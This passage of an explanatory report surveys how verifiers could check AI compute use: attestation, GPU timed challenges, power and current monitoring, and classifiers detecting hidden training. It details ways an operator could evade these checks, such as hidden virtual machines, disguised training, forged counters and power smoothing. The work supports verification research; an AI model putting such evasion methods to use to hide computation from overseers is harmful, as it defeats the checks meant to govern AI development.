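5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the register's value with the value that approved software would produce.

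The register works like the hash chain of an audit log. If H is the hash function, cₙ is the hash of component n and rₙ is the register's value after that component, then

rₙ = H(rₙ₋₁, cₙ).

Suppose a server loads firmware, a bootloader, an operating system and a program that runs an AI model, in that order. If the operator replaces the operating system, the bootloader hashes the replacement before starting it, so r₃ is wrong. The replacement can then add any hash to the register, but to reach the approved r₄ it would need to find an input that turns the wrong r₃ into that value. With a 256-bit hash, this would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Restarting the server clears the register but also restarts the measurement.

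The nonce prevents the operator from saving a good report on Monday and presenting it again on Friday, when the server is running something else. Checking the versions matters because a chip whose built-in software has a known flaw may sign false reports.

To know which value to expect, the verifier needs a trusted copy of the software. If the operator publishes source code, the verifier must also confirm that the program on the server was built from that code. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that most software doesn't yet meet this standard, and that meeting it may be especially hard for AI software, which is often complex and secret.

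A failed check must also lead to some action. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. A model's developer can enforce the check by encrypting the model and releasing the decryption key only to a server whose attestation report passes.

### Protected memory on processors and GPUs

A server's administrator can normally read whatever is in its memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating part of the processor and, in most designs, encrypting data before sending it to the memory chips. Intel's early version, SGX, protects a single program. Newer versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, can usually read their memory, but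 it can read a protected machine's memory only in encrypted form.

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, whose memory the main processor's encryption doesn't cover. NVIDIA therefore added a protected mode to its H100 data-centre GPU. The GPU has its own key, produces its own report and exchanges encrypted data with the protected virtual machine. A verifier can request the GPU's report and the virtual machine's report together.

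This arrangement is attractive for AI governance because an auditor can check which software handles people's requests without reading the requests. A customer's phone or computer can make the same check before sending anything. Gloria Z, who wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that companies already have a commercial reason to build such systems, so regulators might not have to force them to.

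### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report proves that particular software was loaded on a particular genuine chip, provided the chip and its keys are sound. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, stresses that the hardware protects the environment a program runs in but doesn't guarantee that the program itself is trustworthy.

Software can change after the chip has measured it. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes an attestation system for catching cheaters in Linux games. The system measures files when they start to run, so it can't detect code inserted into a running program's memory, and tests confirmed this limit. An AI server has the same weakness if an administrator can log in and modify running programs. Designers can reduce the risk by leaving out remote login and other tools that change a running system.

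The measurement can also miss something that was there from the start. For example, a program may read a settings file that determines whether it saves users' prompts. If the measurement covers the program but not the file, the operator can turn on saving without changing the register's value. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's system for private AI processing in which the security company Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities.

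Approved software may have a hidden function too. If a program starts a secret job whenever it receives a certain phrase, its hash doesn't change when the job runs, so every report will be valid. Only somebody who examines the program could find the function. The Trusted Computing Group suggests either one thorough audit that all of a cloud company's customers can rely on, or publishing the program so that anyone can inspect it. Publishing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will, but it makes it harder for an operator to use a malicious version and later deny it.

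An attestation report covers only one machine, which is the most serious gap for someone looking for secret activity. An operator could run an approved virtual machine that passes every check while the hypervisor starts a second one with a different model and no monitoring. The approved machine can't detect the second because the two are isolated. The verifier also gets no report from a chip it doesn't know about.

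Gloria Z gives an example of how a small share of a data centre's capacity could support a significant secret job. In a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, one per cent of capacity is 10¹⁷ operations a second. A secret job running at that rate would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Every declared job could have a valid attestation report throughout that time.

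Requiring a report from every GPU would help only if the verifier had a complete list of GPUs and could establish that the reported software used each one's full capacity. The verifier would need a physical inventory to compile the list and some measure of how busy each chip is to establish how its capacity is used.

### Keeping a GPU too busy for other work

A verifier can limit hidden work by sending the GPU a problem that uses all its capacity and timing the answer. If the GPU is also doing something else, the answer should be late.

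An earlier system, *SAGE* (2022), used timing to check code on a GPU that had no attestation hardware. It sends the GPU a function that computes a checksum (a short number derived from data) of the function's own code. An altered function either returns the wrong checksum or takes measurably longer to return the right one. The verifier repeats the check with different inputs, and correct answers on time are evidence that the code is intact. A protected program on the main processor can then use the GPU for real work.

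*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether challenges could reveal how busy a GPU is, even if the operator controls both the GPU and its server. It tried four kinds of challenge on two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the older, smaller T4.

| Challenge | What it occupies | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash is below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Continuous computing and power |
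| Do a long calculation whose steps must run in order | General-purpose cores | T4 | Continuous computing and power |
| Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic | H100 | High power use |
| Compute a hash from data that must stay in the GPU's memory | Memory | H100 | Most of the GPU's memory |

Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. On the T4, for instance, the hash search took longer alongside a model using about 9 gigabytes of memory than alongside one using 2.

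The hash search detects a small hidden job slowly because its solving times depend on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so after n puzzles the uncertainty in the average time is the mean divided by √n. To detect a 10% slowdown at three standard errors, a verifier who already knew the normal average would need about 900 puzzles. A 1% slowdown would take 90,000. The calculation with ordered steps gives much more consistent times, so it needs fewer repetitions, but it puts little load on the tensor cores that a hidden model would use most.

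The memory challenge gave the clearest result. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU must combine it with scattered parts of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, and Monfared and colleagues could still tell the cases apart when they sent the challenges over a network.

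They also ran language models beside the 60-gigabyte block. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit, so part of the block spilled into main memory and the answers became visibly slower. But a smaller model might fit. A common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the block leaves 20 free, and a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs only 14. Across 1,000 such GPUs, the free space would total 20,000 gigabytes, and operators routinely split large models across many chips. The verifier would have to fill nearly all of the memory to rule out hidden work.

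That makes the test most practical for GPUs that the operator has declared idle. On a busy GPU, the block would take memory from legitimate work. Gloria Z suggests using the declared model itself as the data, so that the GPU can answer in time only if that model is in its memory.

An operator might also move the block out just after one challenge and put it back before the next. In the tests, the wait between challenges was equally likely to be any length up to 120 seconds. If the test always detects a missing block, an operator who used the memory for the first 12 seconds after each challenge would have a 10% chance of being caught each time. Over an hour, or about 60 challenges, the operator would have a 0.2% chance of going undetected.

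Nobody has measured how often a timed challenge would raise a false alarm. Monfared and colleagues left a formal threshold, and the rates of false alarms and missed detections, to later work. Even if all 550 of their measurements came from honest use and none was late, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At one challenge a minute, that would mean about eight false alarms a day on every GPU.

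### When another chip answers the challenge

The operator may be able to cheat on all these challenges because they run on its own hardware. For example, an undeclared GPU could answer while the declared one does secret work. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding errors, which differ between GPU models. It could reveal that a T4 had answered for an H100, but not that one H100 had answered for another.

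Challenging every declared GPU at the same moment would limit this trick, because the operator would have to occupy at least as many chips as it had declared. It would not limit what any additional chips did. The verifier also has to time the answers with its own clock, because the operator could falsify times measured on the server.

Monfared and colleagues accept that their measurements indicate how a GPU is being used but don't prove it. Better evidence would require features that AI chips lack. They find that even the H100 has no log of its own use that is protected from tampering by the operator, and that an administrator can reset, suppress or forge its activity counters.

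If a chip had an operation counter that nobody could reset, each signed report could include the total number of operations the chip had performed. The verifier could subtract the declared work from that total to see how much was undeclared. But detailed counters can expose secrets, because the number of operations a program performs may depend on the data it is processing. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance that exploited this on AMD's protected virtual machines. A daily total would probably reveal much less than a count taken every millisecond. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) proposes measuring the electric current from outside the chip instead of using on-chip counters.

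### Physical attacks since 2025

Even a complete measurement proves nothing if the operator can forge the signature on it. In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a device to its memory and extract secrets from a trusted execution environment. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on Intel's systems these secrets can include the key that signs the reports. An attacker with that key could produce a convincing report for software the server had never loaded.

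NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. One of the attacks, TEE.fail, exploited this dependence to break the GPU's attestation too, SecurityWeek reported.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps them outside the scope of the company's protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD does not plan a fix. AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated scope requires, as in December 2025, when it released updates for a different flaw that also needed physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Software updates can't remove the main weakness behind the 2025 attacks, which lies in how the processors encrypt memory. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware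 that removes it.

Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud company read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports.

One response is to certify who looks after a server. Intel has proposed a certificate in which the owner vouches for a machine, and Sakurai built a similar system that also works with other manufacturers' chips. The owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the identifier in the attestation report. This adds about five milliseconds and stops an outsider from passing off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre.

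These certificates help a customer who trusts a cloud company to keep its machines physically secure, but not a verifier who suspects the company itself, because the company has physical access to the machines. Sakurai's design explicitly doesn't cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A treaty inspector would face that kind of attacker, possibly one with a government's resources. The inspector would also have to trust the chip manufacturer, which could certify a false key and might be based in the country under inspection.

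### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a large service it introduced in 2024. When a request to its AI features is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that these servers use each request only to answer it, then delete it, and that even Apple's staff can't read it.

Apple publishes the hash of every software version in a public append-only log so that outsiders can check this promise. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. The servers have no remote login and block any code outside the approved software, which reduces the risk of changes after the measurement.

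Apple also publishes the software. Researchers can inspect it, compare it with the log and run it in a simulated server on a Mac, as described in MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). However, Apple releases the source code for only some parts. It can also take up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so phones may rely on a version that no outsider has examined. The log still commits Apple to that version, so researchers can find a hidden function later, but only after people have used the version.

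The inspection has found faults. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw that could have exposed data connected with users' AI requests. This is encouraging evidence that outsiders examine the system, but it also means that a server could pass attestation while running vulnerable software.

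Users still have to trust the hardware and the people who handle it. Apple photographs the components of each server before sealing it, checks the server again at the data centre and has an outside observer monitor the process. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over server preparation between May 2025 and April 2026. Members of the public can't repeat these checks, although they can check the software. Users must also trust the phone, because Apple's software on it decides whether a server has passed attestation.

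Apple sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's internet address, so that an attacker who has compromised one server would find it difficult to direct a particular person's requests to it.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, where it would run on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent list of all the hardware used. For components that could leak users' data, attestation requires keys from at least two independent companies, so one stolen or falsely certified key should not be enough to defeat a phone's checks. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and promised to publish the software for these servers as well.

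Private Cloud Compute was built to protect requests, and its attestation covers only the servers that receive them. If Apple or Google used other servers in the same building to train a secret model, no phone would contact those servers, and the public log would look the same.

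## Recognising hidden AI work from power and current

Attestation covers only the servers that produce a report, but every chip draws electricity when it computes, whether or not the operator has declared it. A verifier who measures that electricity may be able to tell training from inference, because the two draw power in different patterns. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a separate use of power measurements, which is to estimate how much hidden work a data centre could be doing.

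### How training, inference and idling draw power

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. The optimiser then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running inference on it, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

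In the recordings of GPU current in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the current fluctuates strongly during the forward and backward passes, then briefly goes quiet during the weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the update's speed to depend mainly on how fast the GPU can move data in and out of memory, so it does less arithmetic than the passes. An idle GPU is also quiet, but its fluctuation is mostly high-frequency noise, while an update's is mostly below 10 kilohertz.

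A language model answers a request in two phases. It reads the whole prompt at once, which uses the GPU's arithmetic circuits heavily, then generates the answer one token at a time, which mostly means fetching data from memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that reading the prompt draws high power briefly, while generating text draws less power for longer. On one A800 GPU, *AIMeter* (2025) measured a peak nearly 90 watts higher during prompt reading. Requests arrive irregularly, so the power draw of a server handling many of them usually doesn't rise and fall at regular intervals. An idle GPU draws a small, fairly constant current.

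A single average is not enough to separate these kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of data moved. About 35% fell within the range for training, and processing a prompt could match training almost exactly. Detectors therefore rely mainly on how the power changes over time.

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time, pause together to exchange results, and compute again, so their power draw swings up and down. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a design for power supplies that absorb these swings, an H100's power falls by about 80% during the pause, and a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of real training jobs whose swings repeated at intervals ranging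 from one second to tens of seconds.

Such swings can be large enough to detect outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements from the utility Dominion that contained an oscillation of about 0.4 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. The oscillation at first looked like a stability problem on the grid.

### Counters on the chip and probes on the cable

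The cheapest way to measure a GPU's power is to use the sensor already inside it. NVIDIA's GPUs have counters for power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and a program on the server can read them without slowing the GPU down.

The built-in power sensor is coarse, producing a new value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the accuracy of the readings from more than 70 GPUs, using an external meter where they could. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power during only 25% of the running time, so even a large change in power draw during the other 75% would not affect the reading.

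For a verifier, the bigger problem is that the operator's software reads the counters. It could invent the values, or replay values from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier can't fix this, since the false readings may look exactly like permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that trusting the counters would require a path from the sensor that the operator can't alter, a signature on each reading, and proof that the monitoring program is the right one. Monfared's team found, while testing timed challenges, that even the H100 does not protect its activity counters this way.

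The verifier can instead use its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around the GPU's power cable. Changes in the current alter the magnetic field around the cable, which produces a voltage in the coil. The team recorded the coil's output about ten million times a second. The coil needs no software on the server. To deceive it, the operator has to interfere with it physically or change what the GPU is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends separate devices of this kind to avoid the security problems of features built into the chip.

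A probe needs physical access to the server and a casing that reveals tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably also have to monitor the site continuously.

The operator also has reason to distrust the probe, because other researchers have used physical traces of computation to recover a model's structure and parameters. They have also reconstructed users' text from the behaviour of some models. A probe that samples less often should expose less, although the team did not test this. Their classifier was still about 95% accurate at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

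### Learning the forbidden work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to detect forbidden work from power and current measurements. In the more obvious one, the verifier runs many examples of training, inference and other jobs on its own chips, labels them, and trains a classifier that it can then use elsewhere.

This approach requires no access to the operator's code, and an alarm clearly means that the work resembles training. But the operator may use different chips, models or software from those in the examples. It can also disguise its training in a way the verifier didn't anticipate. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such a classifier would work against a government willing to accept some loss of speed.

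Rahman and Tajdari tested the approach with nine of NVIDIA's built-in counters, which they read once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight GPUs at a time. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. The rest were inference or other work such as rendering and scientific computing. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

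The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second recordings in the whole collection. When the team left one GPU model out of training and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. The false-alarm rate was 3.06%, or about 88 false alarms a day on each GPU at one decision every 30 seconds.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught all of the training hidden that way. In a more realistic test, they left one of the 20 families of disguise out of the examples each time. The classifier then caught about 92% of the hidden training on average, but only 42.6% for the hardest family, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several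 GPUs, which matters more because large models need many GPUs.

They also compared the GPU's power counter with a plug-in wall meter while running 49 jobs on a desktop computer. The two readings generally rose and fell together. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the wall meter read 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU's counter, but with some disguises the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because the rest of the computer was working harder. A verifier who compared the two would have noticed this extra work, which the GPU's counters alone did not reveal. The comparison also makes the counters harder to forge, since false power readings would have to fit those from the wall meter.

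Gargiulo and Kulp's probe did not use the counters. They recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each on a single H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their classifier assigned 97% to the right category out of training, inference and non-AI work, even though it had no examples from the models they tested it on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

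The 97% figure covers only part of ordinary inference, because all the inference traces came from reading prompts and none from generating text. Every training trace also contained at least one complete update, which a five-second recording of a slower training job might not.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a check for the update's brief dip raised that to at least 98%. They had set the check to cause no false alarms in the ordinary recordings, but it caused some in recordings they had kept aside for testing.

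The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At 69%, an operator would need more than three times as many GPUs to finish in the same time. That is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, but a government that badly wants a forbidden model might accept it.

A classifier can also learn from examples of forbidden work alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a classifier fitted only to power readings from training Llama models. It recognised Qwen training, though Qwen is a different model family, and distinguished it from inference. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell closer to the classifier's boundary. These tests also used a single GPU.

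### Learning the permitted work

Scher and Thiergart's other approach is to learn the signatures of permitted jobs and flag everything else. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that a permitted job is running and record its signature. After they leave, a monitor checks whether the chips' activity stays close to one of the recorded signatures.

The examples then come from the operator's own chips and software. Hidden training is also harder to disguise, because it has to look like one particular declared job rather than just look unlike training. The operator can keep its later data private, since a model answering questions about sport should produce much the same trace as one answering questions about national security.

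The main drawback is that inspectors would have access to the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their own government. Each new kind of work would also need a new recording.

In November 2026, Kimpson published the first test of this approach with an external probe, having found no earlier one. The test used one H200 GPU and a small, 168-million-parameter language model, and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor learned only three kinds of declared work: reading prompts, generating text and idling. It used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each observation from the rest. Unusual observations need fewer splits, so they get higher scores.

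The monitor scored five seconds of current at a time, moving forward one second each time. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of the scores from those recordings exceeded it.

On the main test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the text generation. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so reaction time could be measured only for the other 141, where the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In the shorter recordings used for development, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the scored stretches for every group of disguises, although it had not learned from any of those disguises.

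The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idling. Only 28 minutes were text generation, and the test day included no prompt reading. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. A longer test on a busy server would give much better evidence of whether inspectors could tolerate the false alarms.

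Kimpson's results also help to compare the two approaches. A classifier built from labelled examples of training on the same GPU found all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms during text generation. The gap between the approaches was much larger for classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One, trained with their disguised examples, flagged all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training. The other, trained without those examples, accepted nearly all of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Part of this may be because the two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, but a verifier who moves a classifier from one site to another would face the same kind of difference.

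A monitor that learns only the permitted work can also flag undeclared work other than forbidden training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation and perhaps inspect, as with an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, but not proof of forbidden training.

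The margin was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score for the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from resampled recordings, it varied between 0.545 and 0.641. None of the disguises had been tuned to this monitor, and an operator who could experiment with a copy of it might close a gap that small.

### Loud and silent failures

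A monitor of this kind depends on reference recordings of declared work. In Kimpson's design, one set of recordings trains the monitor and another sets its threshold. Either set may lack a declared job because of an honest mistake, or contain hidden training that the operator ran during the recording.

Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can make the monitor fail. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so the verifier sees the same result as with a good monitor and an honest operator.

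| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Positive control using known training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Finds all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | Flags 100% |
| Both parts contain only text generation | Flags it | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Not needed to notice the fault |
| Examples contain only text generation; threshold recordings also contain idling | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms | Flags 0.17% |
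| Training added to the threshold recordings (5% of the total) | Misses one hidden run entirely | Flags less than before | Flags at least 99.66% |
| Training added to the examples (7% of the total) | Misses full training | Flags no more than before | Flags none of the same kind of training, but all of a lighter kind |

The third row shows how an innocent mistake can disable the monitor. The monitor was not trained on idling, so it gives idling high scores. Those scores help to set the threshold, which rises from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. Adding more declared work to the threshold recordings makes the monitor worse, but it could easily look like an improvement because the alarms on idling stop.

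A positive control exposes this failure at once, because the monitor flags almost none of the known training.

The same control does not expose the failure in the fourth row. The monitor still flags ordinary training, which scores well above the raised threshold, but it misses a hidden run that looks more like declared work and now scores below the threshold. Kimpson caused this with only 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recordings. The verifier therefore needs controls that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training might. In the last row, the result depends on whether the control is the same kind of training that contaminated the examples.

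Even with controls, inspectors have to be sure that the operator is not training a model while they record the reference, so they need temporary access to the code. Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a template face a similar problem, because they must first establish that the template is genuine.

One recording session is also not enough. Kimpson built small references from a few minutes of text generation on one day. These references flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. A data centre that serves many models to a changing number of users would need far more recordings than this study used, and Kimpson did not test how the task grows with more models and users.

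### Finding training at a data centre's power meter

A probe on one GPU's cable can't reveal other GPUs that the inspectors haven't found. A meter on the building's main supply covers everything that supply powers, including undeclared chips, but it typically takes only about ten readings a second and combines the power of thousands of GPUs. The dip in power from a single update is too brief for the meter to detect, but it may still pick up the slower rhythm of thousands of GPUs computing and pausing together.

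Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a verifier could find that rhythm. They used simulated power measurements because they had none from a real data centre. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which power alternates between high and low periods that vary somewhat from one cycle to the next. In the simulated data centre, one job used 90% of the power available for AI work, and the detector had to decide whether that job was training or inference.

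The rhythm of real training drifts because every GPU waits for the slowest one, and hardware slows down or recovers over time. A detector that looks for a fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. In the simulation, one such detector found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted by about 0.4 hertz.

Kimpson and colleagues used a method developed for tracking sounds in passive sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, in each frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. If kⱼ is the number of the frequency chosen in frame j, and Lⱼ(kⱼ) is the logarithm of its strength relative to the middle value in that frame, the path's score is

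V = (1/36) × [Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|].

The first sum raises the score for strong frequencies, and the second subtracts one point for each step up or down between frames. A drifting rhythm scores high because the path can follow it, while random variation from inference does not, because its strongest frequency keeps jumping.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, this tracker found at least 96% of undisguised runs, even with the largest drift tested. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cuts detection to 32%, because it cancels out a rhythm that repeats about once a second. An ordinary electricity meter that reports average use every 15 minutes would be useless here.

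The team tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, and the tracker still found at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Only the strongest version of one disguise hid a run most of the time, escaping detection in 73% of five-minute windows. But a large training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine results from many windows.

Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated innocent windows. If a fraction p of the innocent windows score at least as high, the window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, while one with p = 0.64 contributes about 0.6. The test multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough. For innocent windows the factors average 1, and if the windows are independent, the chance that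 the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

The table gives the results for 200 simulated runs with each of the two strongest versions of the disguise. The extra computing is what the operator needs to train an equally good model.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
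| Caught within one day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |

Longer observation would not catch many more of the runs that escaped with the second version. For 25 of the 200, the product did not tend to grow at all, so this test would not flag them however long it continued. The team measured the extra computing that the disguise requires by training a model with only 30 million parameters. It fell from 93% to about 81% when they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise. Nobody knows whether it would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

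Jobs that don't train a model can also set off the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such jobs with a rhythm similar to training, including a repetitive non-AI calculation and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. More elaborate classifiers, which used the tracker's score and other features of the power, labelled at least 97% of each as training. Power equipment can also produce a rhythm. A single A100's power management produced one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, a range that includes the rhythm in Dominion's records.

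This should be less of a problem in a large data centre, because the power controllers on separate cards are not in step. With 10,000 GPUs, the controllers' combined rhythm would be only about 100 times as strong as one card's, while the rhythm of synchronised training would be 10,000 times as strong. A verifier could also keep a list of known innocent rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list might try to make hidden AI work look like one of them.

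The simulation's weakest part is its model of inference. Kimpson and colleagues built this model from published descriptions of how AI services work and did not check it against measured power. If real inference has more regular rhythms than the model assumes, false alarms will be more common than the study suggests. The study also covers only training that repeats within the range of frequencies it searched. Some real jobs with cycles lasting tens of seconds would fall outside that range, and detecting them would require longer frames.

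Operators also have an innocent reason to remove the rhythm, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, an American utility, already limits how strongly a data centre's power may vary at these frequencies. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 GPUs. Power-smoothing software there completely removed the pulses of a large training run and reduced performance by less than 3%.

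That overhead is far smaller than for any effective disguise in the simulation, which did not include equipment able to flatten the load completely. Smooth power draw is therefore not evidence that a data centre isn't training, or that it has something to hide. If the building's electrical equipment does the smoothing, the verifier can put the meter between that equipment and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. If the smoothing happens on the GPUs, as at Meta, moving the meter won't recover the rhythm. A fast probe on a GPU's cable might still pick out the updates, but none of the four studies tested one against Meta's software.

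## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Power-smoothing software removes the regular power swings of training from a meter's readings, but the chips still use energy for every operation. A verifier could therefore compare a data centre's total energy use with what its declared work should have needed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested that energy use above reported levels might reveal unauthorised training. This check would suit rules based on the amount of computation, such as a since-revoked US executive order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

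*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* simulates a data centre's power meter to examine how many extra operations an operator could run without making the total energy use look suspicious.

Two assumptions favour the verifier. One is that the meter is accurate and covers all the power. In a real building, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. The other is that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm but recomputing the work might. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the chips' clock speeds and what the chips do when idle.

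### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. The energy for one operation is roughly

r = α × (C / N) × V²,

where α is the share of the circuitry that switches, C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), N is the number of operations per clock cycle, and V is the voltage. The operator can change all of these except the physical design of the chip, and a power meter doesn't measure any of them separately.

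The team measured how much the energy per operation varies on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020. They had the GPU multiply large matrices because the exact number of operations can be calculated.

| What the operator changes | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | From 32-bit numbers with decimals to 8-bit whole numbers |
| Data | 1.88 | From all zeros to data chosen to make as many bits flip as possible |
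| Where the data are stored | 1.04 | From memory on the chip to the GPU's main memory |
| Voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed, because the team could not control the clock speed |

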